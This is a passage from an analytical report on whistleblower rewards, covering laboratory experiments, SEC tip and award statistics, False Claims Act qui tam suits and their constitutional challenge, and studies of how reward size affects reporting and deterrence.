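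Even in this version, protected employees reported about half of the innocent employers. They lost nothing by making a false report, whereas in real life it can damage a career, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect false reports to be rarer outside the laboratory. Their expectation applies to job protection. Relocation would be a greater sacrifice for an employee with a comfortable life, but it might attract someone who already wanted to emigrate. None of these experiments included such a person.

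### Paying accomplices

In experiments on cartels, the people who could report are guilty themselves. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had participants play competing firms that could agree on prices. According to Butler and colleagues, rewards made members more likely to report the cartel, but prices did not fall. Bigoni and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment in which the firms met repeatedly and the first member to report would receive a reward. The reward led to high reporting rates and strongly deterred cartels, as Spagnolo's model had predicted.

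In an experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017), participants played firms that could bribe officials for illegal services. Amnesty and a reward for whoever reported the deal strongly deterred bribery when the two sides dealt with each other only once. The effect was weaker when they dealt with each other repeatedly, probably because someone who reports a long-standing partner also gives up the profits from future deals. Spagnolo and Nyreröd conclude that higher rewards may be necessary in such cases.

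Reuben and Stephenson (2013) let participants report teammates who cheated, but participants knew that a report would bring a penalty for the whole group. They reported cheating less often in groups they had formed themselves than in groups the experimenters had put together. Insiders who joined an organization because they shared its goals, or who picked their own colleagues, may be less willing to report than participants in the randomly assembled teams used in most experiments.

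### From the laboratory to a real report

Survey answers are the furthest from real reporting, because respondents can say they would report without risking anything. Feldman and Lobel relate their results to a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think themselves more ethical than others. Respondents who think this way probably overstate how likely they are to report, and may also understate how much money would influence them.

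The laboratory participants' decisions could change what they earned. But most of them decided before they knew whether there was a violation, so they did not feel the fear or anger that an actual discovery might cause. Brandts and Charness (2011) reviewed dozens of experiments and found no effect that appeared when participants decided in advance but disappeared when they reacted to real events. This is good evidence that an incentive that works in advance decisions also works in immediate ones, though it does not show that the same share of people would report.

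That share probably depends on how much people stand to lose by reporting, and in the laboratory they stood to lose very little. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, an employee who reported without a reward lost $2.50, and only if the manager had broken the law and the computer selected both that stage and that employee's decision for payment. In the Hamburg experiment, dismissal cost an employee about €2.70 in each of the three rounds that counted toward pay. Reporting raised a productive employee's risk of dismissal from 1 to 30 percent, an average loss of less than €0.80 in a round that counted. More than a third of productive employees still did not report a real violation.

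Butler and colleagues' experiment put so little at stake that a modest sense of duty was enough to make someone report. The 17 percent who would report without a reward faced only a small chance of losing $2.50, so their choice is almost no evidence of what an engineer who could lose $800,000 would do. The rewards were also more attractive than real ones, because a student who reported a violation was certain to receive the $5 if that stage counted, while someone who reports to the SEC may wait years and get nothing.

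Ties between coworkers in the laboratory are weak. After the team tasks, Butler and colleagues tested loyalty with a game in which participants did best if everyone chose high effort, on a scale from 110 to 170. Members of a firm chose 124 on average, while members of the public, who had not worked together, chose 119. The tasks had created some loyalty, but weaker ties than those between colleagues of ten years. The researchers also avoided the problem of several witnesses each waiting for another to report, because they used only one randomly chosen employee's decision in each firm.

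At worst, participants in these experiments went home with less money. A state insider may face prison or violence, and so may relatives who stay behind. Such a person might refuse any payment, or might report without payment once the family was safe. Laboratory experiments cannot test how someone in that position would respond to an offer of relocation.

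## Tip and lawsuit counts under the SEC program and the False Claims Act

Unlike the students in the laboratory, people who report to the SEC or file a qui tam suit may be risking their careers. Official counts cover many thousands of their reports, but the totals need correcting before anyone can use them to draw conclusions about incentives.

### Who sends the SEC its tips

The SEC counts tips by fiscal year, from October to September. The table combines SEC figures with those from Mondaq and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The third column shows tips from two people who have filed thousands each year.

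| Fiscal year | All tips | From two people | From everyone else | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,322 | – | – | 760 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | – | – | 348 |

The total number of tips to the SEC more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, but without the two mass filers it grew by about 22 percent. Tips from everyone else drifted down until 2024, so the two filers accounted for all the growth up to then. In 2025, tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, or about 4,000, but the total grew by only 8 percent because the two filers sent about 2,000 fewer. The SEC rounded its 2025 figures, but even if each is off by 500, at least 14,000 tips that year came from other people.

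Even after subtracting two people's tips, the total isn't the number of people who reported, because someone who sends 50 tips about the same company counts 50 times. The lawyers who blame artificial intelligence for the recent surge also told Jarvis that the technology may eventually produce "compelling" cases. They may be right, but they earn fees when their clients win awards, and it will take years to find out.

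Many of these tips probably don't come from insiders. According to the SEC, 28 percent of tips in fiscal 2025 alleged market manipulation and 27 percent alleged offering fraud, which means deceiving people to sell them an investment. Investors and traders can notice both from outside. Only 11 percent, or about 3,000 tips, concerned companies' disclosures and finances, where inside knowledge matters most. Filers choose the categories, and an employee of a fraudulent fund may well choose offering fraud, so 3,000 is only a rough guide to the number of insider tips.

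Mass filing also takes up staff time. If the SEC spent ten minutes on each of the pair's 12,000 tips, the work would take one person about a year (2,000 hours). At an hour per tip, it would take six people a year. A large agency can handle either workload, but a small verification body might have to ignore some honest reports, as the prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment did when false reports increased.

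### Why the award rate says little about quality

In fiscal 2025, the SEC paid awards in 31 enforcement cases, or one for every 870 tips (one for every 480 excluding tips from mass filers). These ratios don't show that almost all tips are worthless, because the tips and the awards come from different years.

After a tip arrives, SEC staff have to investigate, bring a case and obtain a final judgment or order. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and people can claim an award. Staff then make a preliminary decision on each claim, and the SEC issues a final order. Payment can come in a later year than the award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million but awarded only about $60 million, because much of the money was for awards from earlier years.

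This delay can lower the award rate even when tip quality hasn't changed. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 tips a year and 50 of them lead to awards five years later, a rate of 0.5 percent. A publicity campaign then doubles the number of tips without changing their quality. For the next five years, the agency still pays 50 awards a year but receives 20,000 tips a year, so the rate drops to 0.25 percent. It recovers only when the agency starts paying awards for the additional tips.

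The rate also leaves out many useful tips. A report that stops a fraud while it is small may lead to sanctions below $1 million, in which case the reporter gets nothing. Other tips help staff without leading to an award. The SEC (2026) reports that its Retail Fraud Working Group, which looks for schemes aimed at ordinary investors, reviewed many tips and complaints in fiscal 2026, and that this work has led to more than a dozen new investigations. Those investigations will appear in the award figures only if they end in large sanctions and successful award claims.

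Denials are no better as a measure of tip quality. In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people and awards to 48, a success rate of about 15 percent, but most people who send tips never reach the stage of claiming an award. Even when a tip is true, the SEC denies the claim if the person reported only after investigators had asked about the matter, if the information was not original, or if enforcement staff never received or used it. Some people also claim awards for cases unrelated to what they reported. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

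When the SEC reports how many people it has paid, it counts each member of a group that reported together, and it counts a person twice if that person receives awards in two separate orders.

### The fall in awards and the argument over denials

Awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 (Sadoudi, 2026, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*) to just over $60 million two years later. The table shows what happened next, with 2024 figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and 2026 figures from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

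| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People paid | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | over $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | over $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The total awarded fell by three-quarters in 2025 because the awards were smaller. The SEC paid one more person than the year before. It didn't necessarily become less generous, because a few large cases dominate the totals. Under a 2020 rule, the SEC also presumes the maximum rate of 30 percent for most claims worth up to $5 million, so small awards are often already at that rate. In April 2026, the SEC made one award of more than $50 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That was almost a third of the year's total, and without it the average award was about $1.7 million.

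Supporters of whistleblowers disagree about the denials. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* drew attention to the SEC's rejection of all 24 claims it decided that quarter. Since 2016, only one other year had started with three months of no awards. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, takes a more favorable view of the 275 denials in fiscal 2025. In Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he attributes them to the clearing of a backlog of weak claims. McKessy now works for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and benefits if insiders think the program is healthy.

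The SEC went on to pay 65 people, so the first quarter was a poor guide to the year. Staff recommended 82 awards in preliminary decisions during fiscal 2025, which is consistent with part of the slump being a delay. Staff shortages may have contributed. The SEC Office of the Inspector General's *Statement on the SEC’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) describes losses of both employees and contract staff that year. But the SEC still made final decisions on more than 320 people's claims.

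Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC is becoming "more stingy", but finds strong support for the program inside the agency. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size* made a stronger claim partway through fiscal 2026. By then the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, or about $3.5 million each. That is well above the 2025 average, so the claim of a historic low is hard to accept unless the average is calculated differently. A rise in denials could come from harsher decisions or from more weak claims, so settling whether the SEC has become stricter would require the number of claims it decided each year, sorted by strength.

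Future awards may also shrink because the SEC's monetary orders fell in fiscal 2026. They totaled $1.095 billion, but a court treated $235 million of that as already paid in another case. That leaves about $860 million, down from roughly $2.7 billion a year earlier on a comparable basis, according to the National Law Review. Even if every case had begun with an eligible tip and the SEC collected all the money, awards at the 30 percent maximum would total about $260 million. Cases that other authorities bring on the same information could add to this.

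### Whether insiders reacted

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in fiscal 2026, only slightly fewer than the year before, despite smaller awards and more denials. Both the award *A* and the chance of receiving it, *q*, from the earlier inequality seemed to fall, which should have made insiders less willing to report if they were following these events closely.

Although the total barely changed, tips from people other than the two mass filers may have risen or fallen substantially. If the two mass filers stopped, tips from everyone else rose from 15,000 to 26,000, or 73 percent. If they filed 12,000 again, tips from everyone else fell by 7 percent. If they returned to their 2024 level of 14,000, the fall was 20 percent. More people may also have used software to write tips, which would hide a decline in tips from insiders.

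The reaction might also come later. The SEC published its fiscal 2025 figures in February 2026, more than four months into the new fiscal year. An insider who had already hired a lawyer and gathered documents was unlikely to stop because of them. Others may never see an annual report and may judge the program by a news story about one large award. Between 2023 and 2025, tips rose while the money awarded fell by about 90 percent, but this doesn't show that smaller awards encourage reporting, because too much else changed, including the number of enforcement actions, which fell by 42 percent.

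### Lawsuits under the False Claims Act

Insiders filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. That was 32 percent more than the previous record of 980, set a year earlier. Filings rose after Congress strengthened the law's incentives in 1986 and then stayed roughly level for a long time, so such a large increase in one year is unusual.

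Much more money is at stake under the False Claims Act than in the SEC program. Qui tam suits, including some filed in earlier years, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. At the usual 15 to 30 percent, the reporters' shares would be between $800 million and $1.6 billion if the defendants pay in full. Offenders owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, so a reporter's share can approach the value of the fraud. For a $10 million fraud, triple damages are $30 million, and the reporter would normally get between $4.5 million and $9 million.

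Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion. The typical successful insider probably works for a hospital, a drug company or an insurer and can point to bills that the government paid. Clarissa Zafirov, for example, is a family doctor who accused her employer and several insurers of exaggerating how ill patients were and so raising their payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Insiders like her have records and a clear sum of money to recover, but those who know of other kinds of violation may have neither.

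If the Justice Department joins about a quarter of qui tam suits, as usual, it will join roughly 325 of those from 2025 and leave more than 950 reporters to continue alone or give up. The department says both it and reporters acting alone won significant recoveries that year. Joined suits might do better because government lawyers are effective, or because the department picks the strongest cases. Comparing average recoveries cannot distinguish between these explanations.

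Several things changed at about the same time as the recent jump in filings. The Justice Department set up a task force on trade fraud to pursue importers who evade tariffs, for example by disguising where goods come from. Higher tariffs also give importers more reason to cheat, so there may be more fraud to report. The department has also invited cases that serve the administration's policy goals. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) mentions discrimination and gender-affirming care alongside health care fraud. That could lead to more suits even if the amount of fraud stayed the same, because insiders would expect the government to join. Part of the increase could also come from a small group of repeat filers, as at the SEC, and this would not be visible in the total.

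### The constitutional challenge

Companies accused in qui tam suits argue that the suits violate three clauses of Article II of the U.S. Constitution. The Appointments Clause governs how officers of the United States are chosen, the Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. The companies say that private reporters exercise the government's power to enforce the law although nobody in government has appointed them or fully controls them.

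Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional in a 2023 dissent, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said that the Supreme Court should consider the issue in a suitable case. On September 30, 2024, federal judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle became the first judge to hold the provisions unconstitutional when she dismissed Zafirov's suit, which the government had declined to join. Mizelle reasoned that Zafirov had acted as an officer by choosing whom to sue and on what theory, and that she could not appoint herself to that role.

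On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Mizelle's decision. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court held that a reporter does not occupy a "continuing position" established by law and so is not an officer. It sent the arguments about the Vesting and Take Care Clauses back to Mizelle's court without deciding them.

The suits therefore remain lawful everywhere, but defendants can keep challenging them. Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* describes a growing number of such challenges. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Landmark Constitutional Challenge*, by the law firm that won the first ruling against Zafirov, reports that by December 2025 two judges on the Fifth Circuit appeals court had called for it to reconsider its earlier approval of the suits. It also reports that a judge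 in Ohio had cleared the way for an appeal on the question to the Sixth Circuit. Vrabie, Fischer and Schutzer (2026), in *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*, expect more litigation and a request for Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court may be less likely to accept the case because appeals courts do not disagree and part of the case is still undecided.

Mizelle ruled on the last day of fiscal 2024, so the record 1,297 suits were all filed after her decision, which did not visibly discourage insiders. Her ruling did not bind judges elsewhere, and the Justice Department defended the law in court. Some lawyers may even have hurried to file before a higher court could agree with her. A Supreme Court ruling against the suits would matter far more, because people could no longer sue when the government declined to help them.

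### Cheap tips and expensive lawsuits

In fiscal 2025, the SEC received about 20 tips for every qui tam suit filed. The two programs cover different frauds, so the gap does not show which reward works better, but part of it surely exists because a suit takes more effort than a tip. Anyone can send the SEC a tip, while a qui tam reporter has to bring a lawsuit and supply the evidence for it. Two people could hardly file 12,000 such suits in a year. The same requirements probably keep out some honest insiders who know about a fraud but cannot prove it.

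Both counts show that many people will report to a government that offers money, even though most of them will never be paid. Some people also report from abroad, and the SEC receives many tips from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. Neither count measures how many of these people would have reported without a reward.

A new program could publish better counts by giving the number of different people who reported as well as the number of reports, and by following each year's reports until investigators had confirmed or rejected them. The award rate would then compare awards with the tips that led to them, and one person filing many reports would not inflate the apparent number of insiders.

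## Natural experiments on rewards in the United States

American judges and state legislatures have raised rewards in some places but not others. Economists have used these changes to study how many people report, what happens to those who do, and whether firms behave better.

### Three rulings that raised rewards

Dey and colleagues examined 5,138 qui tam suits that reporters filed between 1994 and 2012 in the 94 federal district courts. The three rulings they used each raised rewards in a different way:

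1. In 1994 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, in the western United States, ruled that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a suit it had declined to join. The reporter and the firm could then agree on a bigger payment in exchange for a wider release from liability. Dey and colleagues end this period in 2001, when the same court applied the constitutional ban on excessive fines to triple damages.
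2. In 2002 the appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
3. In 2007 a case in Illinois, which is in the Seventh Circuit, allowed penalties far above the government's loss. Dey and colleagues describe an appeal that the firm lost, but the decision they cite came from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

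The table gives their main difference-in-differences estimates and the range across four versions of the calculation.

| Outcome after rewards rose | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suits | +6.9% | 5.0 to 10.7% |
| Length of the Justice Department's investigation | +36.5% | 29.4 to 39.7% |
| Share of suits the department joined | +3.2 points | 3.0 to 5.2 points |
| Share of suits that settled | +3.0 points | 1.9 to 3.1 points |
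| Share of suits by employees who had first told the firm | No clear change | +0.1 to +1.3 points |

The effect on the number of suits is small. The average court received 2.9 suits a year, so a 6.9 percent increase means roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. If the affected courts had average caseloads, the rulings produced 50 to 70 extra suits in all. The 6.9 percent estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, although the version that gives 10.7 percent is significant at a stricter one.

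Critics of rewards, and Iwasaki's model, predict that employees who can earn a large award will stop warning their employers. Dey and colleagues found no sign of this. In one version of the calculation, the plausible range is from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3 points, which rules out a large drop. But they saw only complaints that ended in a lawsuit, and the rulings raised rewards that were already high.

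### Whether longer investigations mean better information

Dey and colleagues argue that the Justice Department dismisses weak claims quickly and investigates strong ones for longer. The department does spend longer investigating the suits it joins. If they are right, a 36.5 percent increase in investigation length means that larger rewards brought in much more valuable information.

Part of the measured increase in investigation length may come from the method. The calculation includes every court in every year and treats a court-year without suits as an investigation of zero days, and at least a quarter of the court-years had no suits. It also uses logarithms, so a move from zero to the average of 409 days counts as an increase of about 600 percent. If only 6 in every 100 affected court-years went from no suits to one ordinary suit, the measured length would rise by about 36 percent even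 if no investigation lasted longer. Dey and colleagues found a larger increase in suits than that.

The shares of suits joined and settled have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a court-year without suits counts as zero percent. Adding one ordinary suit to 6 in every 100 court-years would raise each share by roughly 1.5 points, about half the measured increase.

The rulings may also have changed how the department behaved. Dey and colleagues note that the 1994 ruling gave it a new reason to join suits, because it could no longer veto a bad settlement in a suit it had not joined. Larger damages also give investigators more reason to pursue the same fraud. To test for such changes, they looked at fraud cases the department brought without a whistleblower, and found much smaller effects. This makes a general change in enforcement unlikely, but it cannot rule out an effect from the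 lost veto, which applied only to qui tam suits.

Nguyen and Perez (2018), in *Privatizing Plaintiffs*, also found that cases lasted longer after rewards rose, but they found no sign that the cases were better. They studied Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, which the states and the federal government fund together. A person who reports Medicaid fraud normally gets a share of only the federal part of the recovery. If the federal government pays half the costs, a 20 percent share comes to 10 percent of the total recovered. A state can double this by passing its own false claims law with a reward. In 2006 Congress offered states a larger part of the recoveries if they passed such laws, and many did.

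Between 2004 and 2016, the new rewards did not increase the number of qui tam suits or change their quality. Cases took longer, and state fraud units brought fewer civil cases of their own. Nguyen and Perez conclude that reporters lack the means to identify and pursue a case, and that money does not solve this. Raising the reward from 10 to 20 percent, for example, would not help an employee who cannot get billing records.

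Their study is also limited to suits that courts had unsealed. They note that changes to these laws rarely get much press coverage, so many insiders may not have known that the reward had doubled. Their result is closer to Dey and colleagues' than it looks, since an increase of 6.9 percent is not far from zero. Together, the two studies suggest that larger rewards bring a few more suits of about the same quality, and the evidence that they bring better ones is weak.

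### The dispute over meritless suits

Critics of the False Claims Act often focus more on the average suit than on the effect of a slightly larger reward. Nguyen and Perez cite several legal scholars, including David Engstrom, who argue that the law invites baseless claims because reporters face no consequences for filing them. This slightly overstates the case, since reporters who sue without the government joining them risk having to pay the defendant's legal fees.

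The outcomes of whistleblower suits give the critics some support. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, obtained records of nearly 6,000 completed suits from the Justice Department. Only 35.7 percent of the health care suits recovered any money. Since 1995, the number of health care suits filed each year that ended in a settlement has stayed at about 75, while total filings have kept growing. Almost all of the growth has therefore been in suits that failed.

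But a suit can fail even if its allegations are true. If the Justice Department has enough lawyers to settle only about 75 health care cases a year, the number of settlements will stay near 75 however strong the other cases are. Total settlements rose from $80.6 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, possibly because the department was choosing larger cases. Leder-Luis adds that reporters abandon some sound cases because of the cost, and that nervous defendants settle some frivolous ones. Nguyen and Perez cite research by Engstrom showing that the department's decision to join a suit also depends on the reputation of the reporter's lawyer, so that decision is an imperfect measure of merit too.

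In an earlier draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote that the 30 percent settlement rate raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. In the 2021 article, they wrote that their findings do not support the critics. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about the average suit and the second is mainly about what happened when rewards rose.

Few of the people who file appear to be professional litigants. Dey and colleagues matched a list of suits obtained by Engstrom with court documents. About 68 percent of the filings came from current or former employees, and 4.5 percent came from customers, the next largest identified group. Of the employees' filings, 97 percent came from people who made only one allegation. The 46 filings by repeat reporters settled slightly more often than the rest (30 percent against 27 percent). Casey and Niblett argue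 in *Noise Reduction* that requiring people to go to court is valuable because it screens out low-quality claims that would reach an agency if a tip were enough.

*Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, proposes limiting any award to $15 million, and to 10 percent of the recovery for people who sue without first using the firm's internal reporting system. It estimates that the $15 million limit would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years, or about $27 million a year. At a 20 percent share, the limit would affect only recoveries above $75 million. It could still reduce the number of suits, because lawyers in these cases usually work for part of the award, and a few very large awards may pay for the many cases they lose.

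Less evidence supports the proposal on internal reporting. Dey and colleagues found that 54 percent of employees who sued had already told the firm. Suits by those who went straight to the government were more likely to settle (31 percent compared with 25 percent), so skipping the internal report was not a sign of a weak case.

Failed suits matter less if they are cheap. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower cases in 2018, a year in which the cases recovered $2.1 billion. Spagnolo and Nyreröd calculate that the SEC's whistleblower office cost at most $2,263 per tip, while successful cases produced about $60,000 in sanctions per tip. Even if the SEC would have found 90 percent of those cases anyway, the office would have paid for itself. But their cost figure leaves out the investigators who follow up the tips, and neither estimate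 includes what innocent firms spend on lawyers.

### What reporters lose and what they get

Dey and colleagues read the complaints of 897 employees who had told their firms about the problem before suing. About 61 percent said that the firm ignored them, and only 6 percent said that it investigated. The employees reported 505 firings, 219 cases of harassment, 135 threats and 82 demotions, while 275 mentioned no retaliation. Dey and colleagues give the shares for firings and no retaliation as 37 and 20 percent, but these are shares of 1,355 entries, and one employee could have several. If each type appears at most once per employee, 56 percent of the employees said they were fired and 31 percent mentioned no retaliation. These are the employees' own claims, made in suits where retaliation can bring extra compensation.

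*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), reached the more pessimistic conclusion that employees seem to lose outright by blowing the whistle. According to Dey and colleagues, 82 percent of the study's 17 employee whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers from listed companies, who spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was as good or better for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent became self-employed. People who never worked again are less likely to keep a career profile, so outcomes for whistleblowers as a whole were probably worse. Six of the 89 had been senior managers, and none of them went straight to a job as good as the one they left. Senior people account for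 only about 4 percent of employee filings.

Dey and colleagues then compared 86 of the reporters with coworkers of similar age and position. They could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. By this measure, the reporters' annual income was 7.3 percent lower after one year and 8.6 percent lower over ten years, or about $6,500. The measure shows a loss only when someone moves to a poorer area, so it misses lost pay when a reporter stays in the same home. Reporters were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to face a court judgment or a lien (a creditor's claim on their property) in the first year. Bankruptcies, divorces and traffic offenses did not rise.

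Dey and colleagues compared these losses with an expected reward of $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a reporter's share of 20 percent. The table shows how many years of a $6,500 annual loss different outcomes would cover, before taxes and legal fees. The second row assumes that the reporter earned $75,600 a year, the average in the study, and had no income during the 1.1 years between jobs.

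| Outcome | Money left | Years of loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, as Dey and colleagues calculate it | $140,000 | 21.5 |
| The same reward, less 1.1 years without pay | about $57,000 | about 9 |
| Median award in a successful health care suit (Leder-Luis) | $250,000 | 38 |
| Suit that recovers nothing | $0 | 0 |

Although reporters come out ahead on average, most are in the last row, because fewer than 30 percent of suits settle. After ten years they have lost $65,000 on the neighborhood measure, in addition to any pay they missed between jobs. Reporters who win wait four years on average for their money.

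The $140,000 is also probably too low as an average. The $3.8 million already includes zeros for courts and years in which no suit settled, so multiplying it by the chance of a settlement counts the failures twice. The 5,138 suits settled for $18.3 billion in total. A 20 percent share of that is about $710,000 per suit, or about $540,000 per reporter, since some suits had several reporters. A few very large cases produced most of this money, and suits filed in 2003 alone account for $4.2 billion of the $18.3 billion.

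Interviews with whistleblowers reveal harms that court records miss. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had reported drug companies, 22 of them insiders. Nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and only a few had set out to file a lawsuit. Many felt that the payment did not match what they had sacrificed, according to Bankhead (2010). Taxpayers Against Fraud, which advocates rewards, describes in *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012) how whistleblowers lose friends who work for the same employer and whose children go to the same school. It adds that ostracism tends to be worse when the fraud is larger and so threatens the company more.

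### Health care compared with other industries

While the studies of court rulings and state laws compare larger rewards with smaller ones, Dyck and colleagues tried to compare having a reward with having none. They collected 216 cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and asked who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

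Health care companies collect much of their income from the government, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often seek a reward through a qui tam suit. Before the SEC program existed, employees who exposed fraud in most other industries usually got nothing. Spagnolo and Nyreröd report that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. The percentages imply only about two dozen health care cases, but the gap is still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

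Other differences between the industries could explain part of the gap. Nurses and billing clerks see false claims as part of their daily work, whereas falsified accounts may be visible only to a few people in a finance department. The employees' share of exposed frauds also depends on how many frauds other people expose. Suppose employees expose seven frauds in each of two industries. If auditors, journalists and regulators expose 43 more in one industry and 10 more in the other, the employees' shares are 14 percent and 41 percent. Rewards probably still explain some of the gap, but the study cannot show how much.

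### Whether firms commit less fraud

Heemin Lee used the investments of state pension funds to study deterrence. If a state's false claims law allows qui tam suits and its pension fund owns shares in a company, someone who exposes accounting fraud at that company can claim a reward from the state. A company can therefore become exposed to the law of a state where it has no offices. States passed these laws at different times between 1987 and 2010, so Lee could compare groups of companies.

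She used two statistical models to estimate the probability of fraud from a company's accounts, for example from overstated inventory or inflated sales. She could not count detected frauds instead, because a law that makes people report also raises detection. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, exposure to a state law reduced the estimated probability of fraud by 7 percent. If that is a proportional fall, a 10 percent chance of fraud would become 9.3 percent. Auditors also charged exposed companies about 5 percent less, which suggests they saw less risk, and auditors lose money if they misjudge it.

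Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, applied the same idea to the SEC program. The program covered nearly all listed companies at once, so there was no obvious comparison group, but it changed less for companies already exposed to state rewards. After 2011 the probability of fraud fell more among companies that no state law had covered. A weakness of this design is that pension funds do not choose shares at random. The 2010 act that created the program also contained many other rules, which may have affected the two groups of companies differently. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found a significant decline in reporting fraud by American companies after the program began.

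Leder-Luis measured deterrence in dollars, using four groups of successful suits about Medicare. They concerned extra payments to hospitals for unusually expensive patients, Botox, a spine operation called kyphoplasty, and unnecessary hospital admissions. For each group, he built a comparison from other kinds of care on which spending had grown in the same way before the suit. If monthly spending on a suspect treatment falls from $100 million to $60 million after a suit, while spending on the comparison treatments rises from $100 million to $110 million, the suit saved $50 million that month. He subtracted any increase in spending on substitutes.

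The four groups of suits settled for $1.9 billion and saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion in the five years after reporters filed them. The estimate covers only the kind of fraud named in each suit, so it leaves out savings from hospitals that gave up other kinds of fraud because they feared a reporter. Leder-Luis also found no evidence that the spine patients suffered. But he chose the largest successful suits, which represent about 7 percent of the money from health care settlements. The ratio of savings to settlement varied widely among them, so we can't estimate the savings from all suits by multiplying their settlements by ten. His method would also credit a suit with savings from any rules Medicare tightened because the suit drew attention to a problem. He does not estimate what would happen without the reward program.

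His work also shows a flaw in paying a share of recoveries. In his model, a reporter and a lawyer sue if the chance of winning, times their share, times the amount recovered, is more than their costs. If the chance is 30 percent, the share is 20 percent and the costs are $300,000, the recovery must exceed $5 million. With triple damages, a fraud of $1 million a year leads to a recovery of about $3 million after one year and about $6 million after two. The insider therefore has a financial reason to report after two years but not after one, although stopping the fraud early would save the government more. Only the first person to file can claim, but this makes waiting risky only if somebody else knows about the fraud. A reward tied to past damage would suit breaches of an AI agreement even less, since late reports of them may be worth so little.

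Deterrence depends on the size of penalties as well as the chance of a report. Call and colleagues (2018), as summarized by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, compared American enforcement actions for false financial statements with and without whistleblowers. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended with larger fines and longer prison terms for executives. This could be because insiders supply better evidence, or because people are more willing to report serious frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. The study does not separate whistleblowers who were paid from those who were not.

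### Why a first reward may matter more than a larger one

Measured responses to larger rewards range from no increase to about 11 percent more suits. These results don't show that rewards hardly matter, because a ruling that raises an existing reward affects only insiders who were already close to reporting, while a new program affects everyone for whom the money is enough.

Suppose 1,000 insiders know of violations. Without a reward 100 of them would report, a reward of $1 million would persuade another 300, and raising it to $1.2 million would persuade 30 more. A study of the increase would find 7.5 percent more reports, from 400 to 430, even though the first $1 million had quadrupled reporting. It would find the same 7.5 percent if 370 insiders would report for nothing and the first $1 million persuaded only 30 more. So the small effect that Dey and colleagues measured could come from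 a program that greatly increases reporting or from one that increases it only a little.

Evidence on programs as a whole suggests a larger effect, but it is less reliable. Nguyen and Perez note that reporters filed fewer than ten qui tam suits a year before Congress strengthened the False Claims Act in 1986, and later filed more than 400 a year. The larger reporter's share may not explain the whole increase, because Congress also raised damages and made suits easier to bring, and government spending on health care was growing. The gap between health care and other industries has the problems described above. Berger and Lee's comparison is the most careful of the three, and it finds that fraud fell by only about 7 percent.

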